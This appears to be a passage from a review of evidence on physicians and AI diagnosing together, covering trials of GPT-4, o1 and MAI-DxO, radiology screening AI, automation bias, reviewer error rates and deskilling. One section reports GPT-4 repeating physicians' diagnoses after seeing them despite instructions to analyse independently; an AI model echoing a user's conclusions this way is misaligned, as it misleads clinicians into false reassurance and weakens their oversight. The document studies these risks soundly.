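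Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the investigators gave GPT-4 the same cases without a physician, its median score was 92%.

These scores measure how well physicians filled in a grid, not how often they made the right diagnosis. The grid covered three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a later study that used the same grid, describes a 19-point scale on which the final diagnosis and next steps account for 4 points. The other 15 are for plausible alternatives and evidence. An LLM can write all this out in seconds, while a physician who spends about nine minutes on a case may leave some of it blank.

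GPT-4's lead may therefore partly reflect fuller answers. The size of the lead is also uncertain because it is based on three runs of six cases. The confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage over physicians working without it is 2 to 30 percentage points.

The physicians' scores barely rose, even though they had access to a tool that scored well on this test. All 22 whose transcripts survived had consulted GPT-4, so they hadn't simply forgotten to use it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians' prompts were part of the problem. The investigators had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas the physicians had no such help. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

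The second trial, published in Nature Medicine as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested physicians on management decisions, such as which test to order or whether to treat. Between November 2023 and April 2024, the investigators randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on five cases, 46 with GPT-4 and 46 without. They gave the physicians information about each case in stages, as it would arrive in practice.

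Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. GPT-4 therefore helped the physicians, but physicians using it did no better than GPT-4 alone. The interval for that comparison runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial could have missed a small benefit from combining the two.

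Some of the physicians' gain probably came from writing more. The graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time made less difference. About the same share of answers could have led to severe harm with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

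It isn't clear why GPT-4 helped in one trial and not the other. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review article, suggests that the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used GPT-4 could explain the difference.

Management decisions give clinicians more chance to contribute knowledge of their own. The Nature Medicine paper gives the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule found by accident in a hospital patient. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, but repeat scans may be better if the patient has a limited life expectancy. A doctor who knows the patient may know which applies, even if nobody has written it down. The written cases couldn't test this, because physicians and GPT-4 received the same text.

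### Consulting the AI before or after deciding

If poor prompting was the problem, a better-designed tool should help. Everett and colleagues tested this with 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, using the same six cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. The final version of their paper, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2026.

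The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. One group of 27 physicians saw GPT-4's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual sources | 75% |
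| Physician answers, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physician sees the AI's analysis, then answers | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |

Physicians did better with this tool whether they saw its analysis first or second, but neither group beat the AI. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better than those who saw it second.

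One weakness of the comparison with physicians' usual sources is that the 75% comes from the first answers of 43 physicians, who then revised them. Anyone who returns to a case may improve an answer, and there was no group that took a second look without AI to measure this effect. The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first had only one attempt, so a second look can't explain their higher score.

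Everett and colleagues credit the tool's design for the improvement over the 2023 trial, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. This is plausible, but their physicians also had more experience with LLMs than those in the earlier trial, and a facilitator showed them how to use the tool.

The revisions give a rough idea of how well physicians told good advice from bad. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so about four in five changes were improvements. In another 83 cases the score stayed the same. Many of these physicians already had full marks, but others kept an answer that could have been better.

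The study also found that the AI's analysis wasn't really independent when the physician answered first. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for overlap. When GPT-4 had seen the physician's answer, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it hadn't, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. GPT-4 had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer.

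An AI that repeats the clinician's diagnoses will also repeat her mistakes, which undermines complementarity. Their agreement may then reassure her when it shouldn't. A developer could avoid this by having the AI diagnose the case before it sees the clinician's answer. That is harder in a system such as AI Consult, which checks the clinician's notes, including her diagnosis. AI Consult may still be good at spotting dangerous plans, but its agreement is weaker evidence than a separate opinion.

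### OpenAI's o1 on emergency records

Newer models have widened the gap between AI and physicians on written cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Science, April 2026). Two experienced physicians also proposed diagnoses using only the same records. Two other physicians graded every list of diagnoses without knowing its source.

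| Share of cases with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The gap was widest at triage, when the record holds the least information. By admission, o1 led the better physician by only about two patients out of 76. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, so small differences mean little.

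Adam Rodman, one of the investigators, told Michigan Public that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". The experiment used real records that nobody had tidied up, which makes it a harder test than a written vignette. But no patient's care depended on o1's answers. The paper calls the experiment a proof of concept and notes that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, rather than name the exact disease.

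The study can't show whether a physician using o1 would have diagnosed better than o1 alone, because no physician used it. The accuracy figures alone don't settle this either. At triage, o1 was right in 51 of 76 cases and the first physician in 42. Always choosing the correct answer when either gave one would yield anywhere from 51 correct diagnoses, if o1 was right in every case the physician was, to 76, if at least one of them was right in every case.

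The investigators also tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on the five management cases from the Nature Medicine trial. By itself, it had a median score of 89%, compared with 41% for the physicians who had used GPT-4, an older model. Nobody tested how well physicians would do with o1-preview, and they would have had much less room to improve on its answers.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the LLM outperformed physicians in all the experiments is too strong. On the six diagnostic cases from the Goh trial, o1-preview's lead over physicians could have been due to chance. In another set of cases, the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Those diagnoses matter a great deal in an emergency department, and an average accuracy score can hide how often a system overlooks them.

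### Microsoft's MAI-DxO and its physicians

The largest reported gap comes from Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which uses LLMs to simulate a panel of doctors. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes a step-by-step benchmark built from 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The physician or AI starts with a short summary and must ask for each further finding or test result. A separate LLM holds the full case and reveals only what they request. The benchmark also adds up the cost of visits and tests.

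*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, while the 21 experienced physicians in the comparison got about 20% right.

Those physicians were all generalists, and they could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. A generalist who met one of these patients would normally look things up and call a specialist. The test fairly compares MAI-DxO with generalists working from memory, but it is weak evidence of how often the health system would have reached the diagnosis.

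In *AI vs doctors* (2025), Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy object to comparing AI with doctors, and note that Microsoft's first results had not been peer reviewed. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it saw the technology as a "complement to doctors and other health professionals". Its comparison of MAI-DxO with unaided generalists can't support that claim, because it didn't measure how doctors perform when they use the system.

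### Dividing the work instead

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, two researchers in medical AI, argue in their *Radiology* editorial, *Beyond Assistance*, for "role separation", in which radiologists and AI do separate parts of the work instead of the same task. Rajpurkar told *Radiology Today* that radiologists who see AI suggestions sometimes defer to them too much (automation bias) and sometimes dismiss correct ones. A summary by RSNA, the North American radiology society, describes three models of role separation.

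In the AI-first model, software does the early work, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the image and the software drafts the report and recommends follow-up. In the case allocation model, the software handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

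Under the AI-first model, the software would summarize the smoking history and earlier scans of the woman with the six-week cough before the radiologist opened her X-ray. Under the doctor-first model, the software would turn the radiologist's findings into a report. Under case allocation, the software might report her X-ray on its own if it looked clearly normal, and send it to a radiologist if it didn't.

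In the first two models, only the radiologist makes a diagnosis, so no one has to choose between two. The AI can still influence that diagnosis, because the radiologist may read the image differently if the summary leaves out an earlier cancer. These models also give up any benefit from the AI's ability to find disease.

Rajpurkar and Topol prefer case allocation, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. In one form of case allocation, the AI rules out normal cases, as in the AITIC trial in Córdoba. In another, the AI's risk score determines how many radiologists read an image, as in MASAI. A service could also send each case to the AI or a radiologist depending on how complex it is.

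The main difficulty is that a person or a program has to sort the cases before anyone knows the answers. In the ten invented cases, sending 2 and 7 to the clinician and the rest to the AI would give a perfect score, but the sorter would have to recognise that the AI will get those two wrong. If the AI does the sorting and is confidently wrong about case 2, no clinician will see that case. The examinations cleared in AITIC included cancers of this kind.

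MASAI combined allocation with assistance, because Transpara also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The trial therefore can't show that separating the roles is better.

The German PRAIM study supports joint work more directly. Radiologists accepted some AI alerts on images they had first called normal, and these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected many others, which spared those women an immediate recall. If the radiologists and the AI had worked strictly separately, either the radiologists would have had no alerts or the AI would have recalled all these women by itself.

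In AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Rishi Seth of Rad AI argues that proposals to replace radiologists wrongly treat their job as pure image analysis, and that AI doesn't yet replicate their judgement. His company sells software to radiologists, so it has an interest in them keeping the work. His objection is strongest for complicated cases, and weaker for a screening mammogram that the software and two radiologists would all classify as normal.

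*Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. Yet one of its main examples is a study in which experts gave up correct judgements after an AI disagreed with them. That finding is a reason to be careful with AI advice, but it weakens the case for AI teammates at least as much as the case for autonomous AI.

Rajpurkar doesn't think AI is ready to take over the range of routine work a senior trainee handles. "We're not there yet," he said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

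Whether a clinician and an AI should work jointly or divide the work probably depends on what information each has. A radiologist and a classifier often work from the same image, so when they disagree, the radiologist may have little extra information to help her decide which is right. This favours dividing at least some of the work. Joint work makes more sense in a consultation, where the clinician has a much better way to settle a disagreement because she can examine the patient and ask another question, provided that she forms her own view and uses what she finds.

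### Why written cases favour the AI

All the LLM studies in this section gave the AI information that other people had already collected by asking about the pain, feeling the abdomen, choosing the blood tests and writing down the results. Collecting this information is part of diagnosis, and a hurried doctor might not have looked for a rash that a written case mentions. The Oxford study of home use showed how much this can matter, since LLMs did far worse when members of the public described the scenario to them.

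Microsoft's step-by-step test partly fixes this, since MAI-DxO had to ask for each finding. But its answers came from an LLM that had the complete published case. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes don't mention an important symptom until the end of the visit.

Written cases also leave out information that doctors normally use. Brodeur and colleagues note that clinicians rely on what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is, and that existing models are more limited with such information. Working only from a record is therefore unfamiliar to doctors but gives LLMs the kind of input they handle best.

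The choice of cases can also bias the result. The New England Journal of Medicine publishes cases because they are instructive, and many are rare. A system that suggested an unusual disease for every patient could do well on them, but in a general practice it would lead to unnecessary tests for many people with colds. A fair test needs to include many patients with nothing serious and count the harm of investigating them.

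The AI's advantage might still hold in a clinic. The emergency records in the Science study were unedited, and o1 still did better than both physicians at triage. LLMs have also improved since these studies. But the studies measure reasoning about information that somebody else has gathered, and the size of the advantage in live care is unknown.

### What a test in live care would need

A trial of whether clinicians and AI diagnose better together has to compare the pair with the clinician alone and with the AI alone. Many trials leave out the last comparison. The Nairobi trial of AI Consult, for example, didn't measure how the AI would have done alone.

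Investigators can measure how well the AI diagnoses alone without treating anyone on its advice. The AI could interview each patient before the visit, as AMIE did in Boston, and the investigators could hide its diagnosis until the clinician had seen the patient and recorded her own. She would then see the AI's diagnosis and make a final decision. The investigators could count how often the clinician and the AI disagreed, which was right, and whether the final decision followed the right diagnosis.

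This design would test only what happens when the clinician decides first. Investigators would have to randomise the order to learn whether it matters. They would also need a group of clinicians who reconsider without AI, since a second look may help by itself. The Nature Medicine paper suggests a similar group for future studies.

Establishing the correct diagnosis would be harder than in a written case. If a clinician orders a scan because the AI suggested a blood clot, the patient's record will contain more evidence about clots than it otherwise would. This problem may also have affected the AMIE study. Doctors who haven't seen the AI's output should therefore decide the final diagnosis several months later. The trial should also follow patients whom both the clinician and the AI thought were well, because it would otherwise miss errors that both made.

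Such a trial would also have to be much larger than the studies with five or six cases. Suppose the AI alone diagnoses 80% of patients correctly and the pair diagnoses 85% correctly. With separate groups, investigators would need about 900 patients in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomised clinicians instead of patients. Recording all three answers for the same patients would be more efficient, but most of the information would still come from disagreements. If the clinician and the AI disagreed about one patient in ten, a trial of 1,000 patients would include only about 100 cases that could show whether the clinician can tell when the AI is wrong.

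## Whether human checking catches the AI's errors

Supporters of several of these roles call them safe because a clinician reviews the AI's output. The studies of joint diagnosis mostly measured average accuracy, which doesn't show how often clinicians notice that the AI is wrong. To measure that, researchers usually have to give clinicians wrong advice on purpose or select cases that the AI got wrong.

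### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a clinician to accept a wrong suggestion, or to overlook something because the AI didn't flag it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* and *Augmentation or erosion?* both describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

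In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the investigators inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

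Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the whole loss came from those cases, reasoning scores on them fell by about 28 points.

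Automation bias may not explain all of that loss. On three cases, physicians in the second group received wrong advice and also lacked the correct advice that the first group had. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. The comparison in the mammogram experiment has the same limitation. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

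*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which doctors could see an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses with consultations in which they could not. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients while the assistant listened and produced possible diagnoses. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Chance could explain this difference. One of the investigators is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

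The 38.8% is a problem for human checking even if automation bias played no part. In these deliberately difficult cases, doctors working alone often reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. A doctor who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to notice it in the AI's answer.

Clinicians can also follow bad advice from other people. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

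Some evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a program couldn't reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The investigators call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's output. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, and the analysis doesn't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

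### When the AI flags nothing

A radiologist can check a false mark by looking at the spot the AI marked, but if the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has to search the whole image to find it, just as they would without the AI.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten NHS breast-screening readers (median experience 14 years) as they read 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They also looked at these images less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They coped well with the AI's false marks, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) suggests that a "clean" AI result may therefore carry the greatest risk of a missed cancer.

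This is better evidence of harm than a comparison between right and wrong advice, because the same readers did worse than they had unaided. But there were only ten readers, and the investigators had chosen a set with far more AI errors than a reader would normally encounter.

A more realistic error rate could make the effect larger or smaller. Readers who see many errors may become suspicious, while those who see a long run of correct results may stop looking for mistakes. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a point Jeremy Wolfe made about cancer screening in an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The AI's misses are even rarer than cancers, and a radiologist like those in the PRAIM study could go months without finding one.

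### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also reject AI advice that is right. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They combined the original first reader's decisions with those of Google's AI, and 22 readers working in pairs settled the cases that needed arbitration. The investigators already knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

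Arbitration removed most of the false alarms. It raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, so roughly 3,900 fewer healthy women were recalled. But the readers also overruled the AI in 93 women who did have cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared between screens, and 52 were found at the next screen. The first reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that appeared between screens, but only 8.8% were still flagged after arbitration.

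Many of these decisions were more reasonable than they look. In 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place, and a reader who saw healthy tissue there had good reason to reject the alarm. But in another 24, the AI had correctly marked the cancer and nothing else. The readers knew their decisions wouldn't affect any patient's care, so they might have been more cautious in practice.

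### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many that are false or unimportant. It can lead clinicians to reject a correct alert without really considering it.

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an independent evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays, in which about 88% of the model's alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. So many false alerts could cause alert fatigue, where doctors learn to ignore the warnings. The evaluation didn't measure how doctors responded, so it doesn't show how much harm fatigue did.

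How often clinicians override alerts is a poor measure of how carefully they check them. They may override many because they are tired of alerts or because most of the alerts are wrong. They may override few because they accept everything or because the software is very accurate. Clinicians at the Nairobi clinics that used AI Consult often set aside good advice, but this became clear only when an expert panel reviewed the cases.

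### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 of 100 cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves one uncorrected. If she catches only 40%, because she has already seen the AI's "normal" result, she leaves three. If she also overturns 2% of the 95 correct answers, she adds about two new errors.

| Reviewer | AI errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
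| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Catches 80%, overturns no correct answers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Catches 40%, overturns no correct answers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Catches 80%, overturns 2% of correct answers | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Catches 40%, overturns 2% of correct answers | 3 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

In the last row, the reviewer has looked at 100 cases and made almost no difference to the number of errors. In general, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she overturns. She reduces the total only if

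c × e > f × (1 − e)

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer overturns 2% of its correct answers, she has to catch more than 38% of its errors to remove more errors than she adds. If a new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, overturning 2% of its correct answers adds about two errors per 100 cases, when there is only one to catch. A reviewer who catches 80% of the new version's errors would have to overturn less than about 0.8% of its correct answers to reduce the total number of errors.

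A reviewer may still be worth keeping when she no longer reduces the total number of errors, because some errors are much worse than others. If she finds two cancers that the AI missed and wrongly recalls two healthy women, the total stays the same, but most people would consider the exchange worthwhile. If she dismisses two cancers that the AI found, she does serious harm even if she also removes several false alarms.

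### Do explanations or warnings help?

Software can explain a result, for example with a heat map of the image areas that influenced it. In a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heat maps reduced junior readers' biased decisions from 41.7% to 20.0% of manipulated cases. Senior radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in six. But *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a randomised study in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points and explanations didn't reduce the harm. An explanation probably helps only if it gives the clinician something to check. Otherwise, a plausible explanation may make her more confident in the wrong answer.

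Warnings showed more promise in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

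The improvement came partly from extra AI opinions, so it isn't evidence that people became better at finding errors unaided. Other LLMs may also be more likely to detect an error that an investigator planted in ChatGPT's answer than one ChatGPT made itself, because LLMs can share the same weaknesses.

### Comparing forms of oversight

Clinicians can check AI in several ways, and each catches different errors.

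| Form of oversight | Where it is used | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's | Second reading, such as PRAIM's safety net; consultation with AI Consult | Errors on which the clinician and the AI disagree | Errors that both make | A full assessment of every case |
| AI's result shown alongside the case | AI-supported mammogram reading in MASAI | False marks that are quick to check | Findings that the AI didn't mark | Little extra time, but less independence |
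| Review of a draft afterwards | Explanations of test results at Stanford | Statements that contradict what the reviewer knows | Omissions and plausible additions | Reading and editing every draft |
| Live supervision | AMIE's chats with patients in Boston | Dangerous advice before the patient acts on it | Harm that appears only later | A clinician's attention for the whole conversation |
| Audit of a sample | Screening in which AI clears people | Faults that recur across many cases | Most individual errors | Large samples if errors are rare |
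| None | Chatbots at home | Nothing before the person acts | Everything, unless the user notices | No clinician time, but the user bears the risk |

Clinicians who record their own judgement first can compare it with the AI's answer, but they can still change a right answer to a wrong one. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* measured how accurately people read X-rays before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Recording first answers also lets a service measure how often its clinicians switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

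The extra work is easiest to justify when a person already reads the images. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a screening service that used AI only after two readers had agreed not to recall a woman. If the AI disagreed, an arbitrator reviewed the case. This extra check found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls.

A service can save some of this work by having a second radiologist read only the cases where the AI disagrees with the first radiologist. In a simulation described in the same review, this cut second human readings by up to 87% without reducing the programme's performance. But nobody would catch an error that the first radiologist and the AI both made.

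Showing the AI's result alongside the case takes less time, and it works best when the result is easy to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds, but checking an LLM's diagnosis may take nearly as much thought as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify. This is a reason to be more cautious about relying on human review in a consultation than in image reading, unless the clinician has already examined the patient and reached her own view.

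Reviewing an LLM's draft has a similar weakness, because the doctor will notice a missing repeat scan only if they remember that it should be there.

Live supervision is the only form that can stop a dangerous conversation while it is happening. It makes sense in an early study, but it can't save much clinician time.

An audit can reveal a fault that no clinician would see from individual cases, such as the sepsis model's failure to flag two-thirds of patients with the disease. But it can't protect most of the patients whose cases it doesn't include.

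### Loss of skill

Human checking also depends on clinicians staying good at the task without AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

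Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists who regularly used AI performed without it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology). They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after.

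The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

The main objection is that the study wasn't randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. After the centres introduced AI, they still did some colonoscopies without it, and those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The mix of patients matters because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, according to HMP Global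 Learning Network. The investigators adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain.

The drop may also reflect a change in habits. Endoscopists who usually have software marking the screen might search less actively when it is off, even if they can still recognise an adenoma. Patients would be worse off either way, but a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill among 13 endoscopists in Norway. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured skill as the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

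| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when the investigators measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once clinicians stop using AI. That wouldn't help a hospital that plans to keep using AI but needs its doctors to manage when the software fails.

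The Norwegian study also had limited ability to detect a loss. For experienced endoscopists, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%. AI hadn't improved their detection, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The less experienced endoscopists kept gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study didn't count the smallest growths, where AI often makes the most difference.

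The evidence therefore supports concern about loss of skill but doesn't establish how common or lasting it is. A hospital could check whether its own staff are losing skill by regularly measuring their work without AI, as *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, it would need about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after. It could therefore monitor a department this way but would struggle to monitor an individual doctor.

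Trainees may fail to develop a skill in the first place. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that if software flags an urgent scan and moves it up the queue, the trainee never gets to find the problem unaided.

### When checking is a real safeguard

Reviewers need enough time to look properly, but services that introduce AI to save time may be tempted to cut that time. In the London study, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimated that reading time would still fall by 40%, assuming that each arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. A programme that budgeted for a 50% fall would leave its arbitrators short of time. Enough time isn't sufficient by itself, though, since wrong advice misled many of the physicians in Pakistan even when they had more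 than 12 minutes per case.

They also had no patient to examine. A reviewer is much more likely to catch an error if she has information that the AI didn't use, such as an examination finding or an earlier scan. When earlier mammograms were available in the London arbitrations, readers said these had changed their decision in 60.0% of cases. Such information can also mislead, since the figure was 65.7% for the cancers that readers wrongly overruled.

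The reviewer must also be free to overrule the AI. Formal permission is not enough if she must justify each disagreement in writing but can accept the AI's answer with one click. A service could ask for a short reason in both cases, at least when the decision is important. It should also avoid rewarding agreement with the AI, which Penda's ranking of clinicians risked doing.

Finally, reviewers need to learn what happened to the patients. In the London study, 80 of the cancers on which readers overruled the AI were found only after the original screening, some of them three years later. In routine care, a reader might never hear about such a case unless the service traced it and showed her the original image. Services could also mix old cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI got wrong, into the normal workload. Reviewers would then get feedback within days and see the AI's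 mistakes often enough to keep looking for them.

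## What patients say they would accept

Most patients want a clinician to make the final decision about their diagnosis, although clinicians often miss an AI tool's errors. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on the subject, covering 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023.

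Overall, 62.0% had a positive view of hospitals and practices that use AI to help with diagnosis. Men were slightly more positive than women (63.9% against 59.9%). Views differed more by knowledge of AI, with 79.7% of self-described experts positive, compared with 46.2% of people who had never heard of AI. Only about 200 respondents were experts, though. People who help to develop AI probably liked it to begin with, so teaching patients about AI might change their minds much less than this gap suggests.

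Busch and colleagues also asked who should make the diagnosis if AI were about as accurate as doctors.

| Preferred arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Doctors and AI together, doctors decide | 72.9% |
| Doctors and AI together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Doctors and AI together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Only 6.9% gave the AI the final say, but 42.9% agreed they would trust a "highly accurate" AI to make a vital decision for them. These answers are compatible because the second statement didn't include a doctor as an alternative. Many people may be willing to trust AI but prefer a doctor when they can have one.

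The sickest patients were the most sceptical. Among those in very poor health, 56% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences of care might explain this, but they couldn't test either idea. The respondents were volunteers, about half of them from radiology departments, so the percentages don't represent patients in general.

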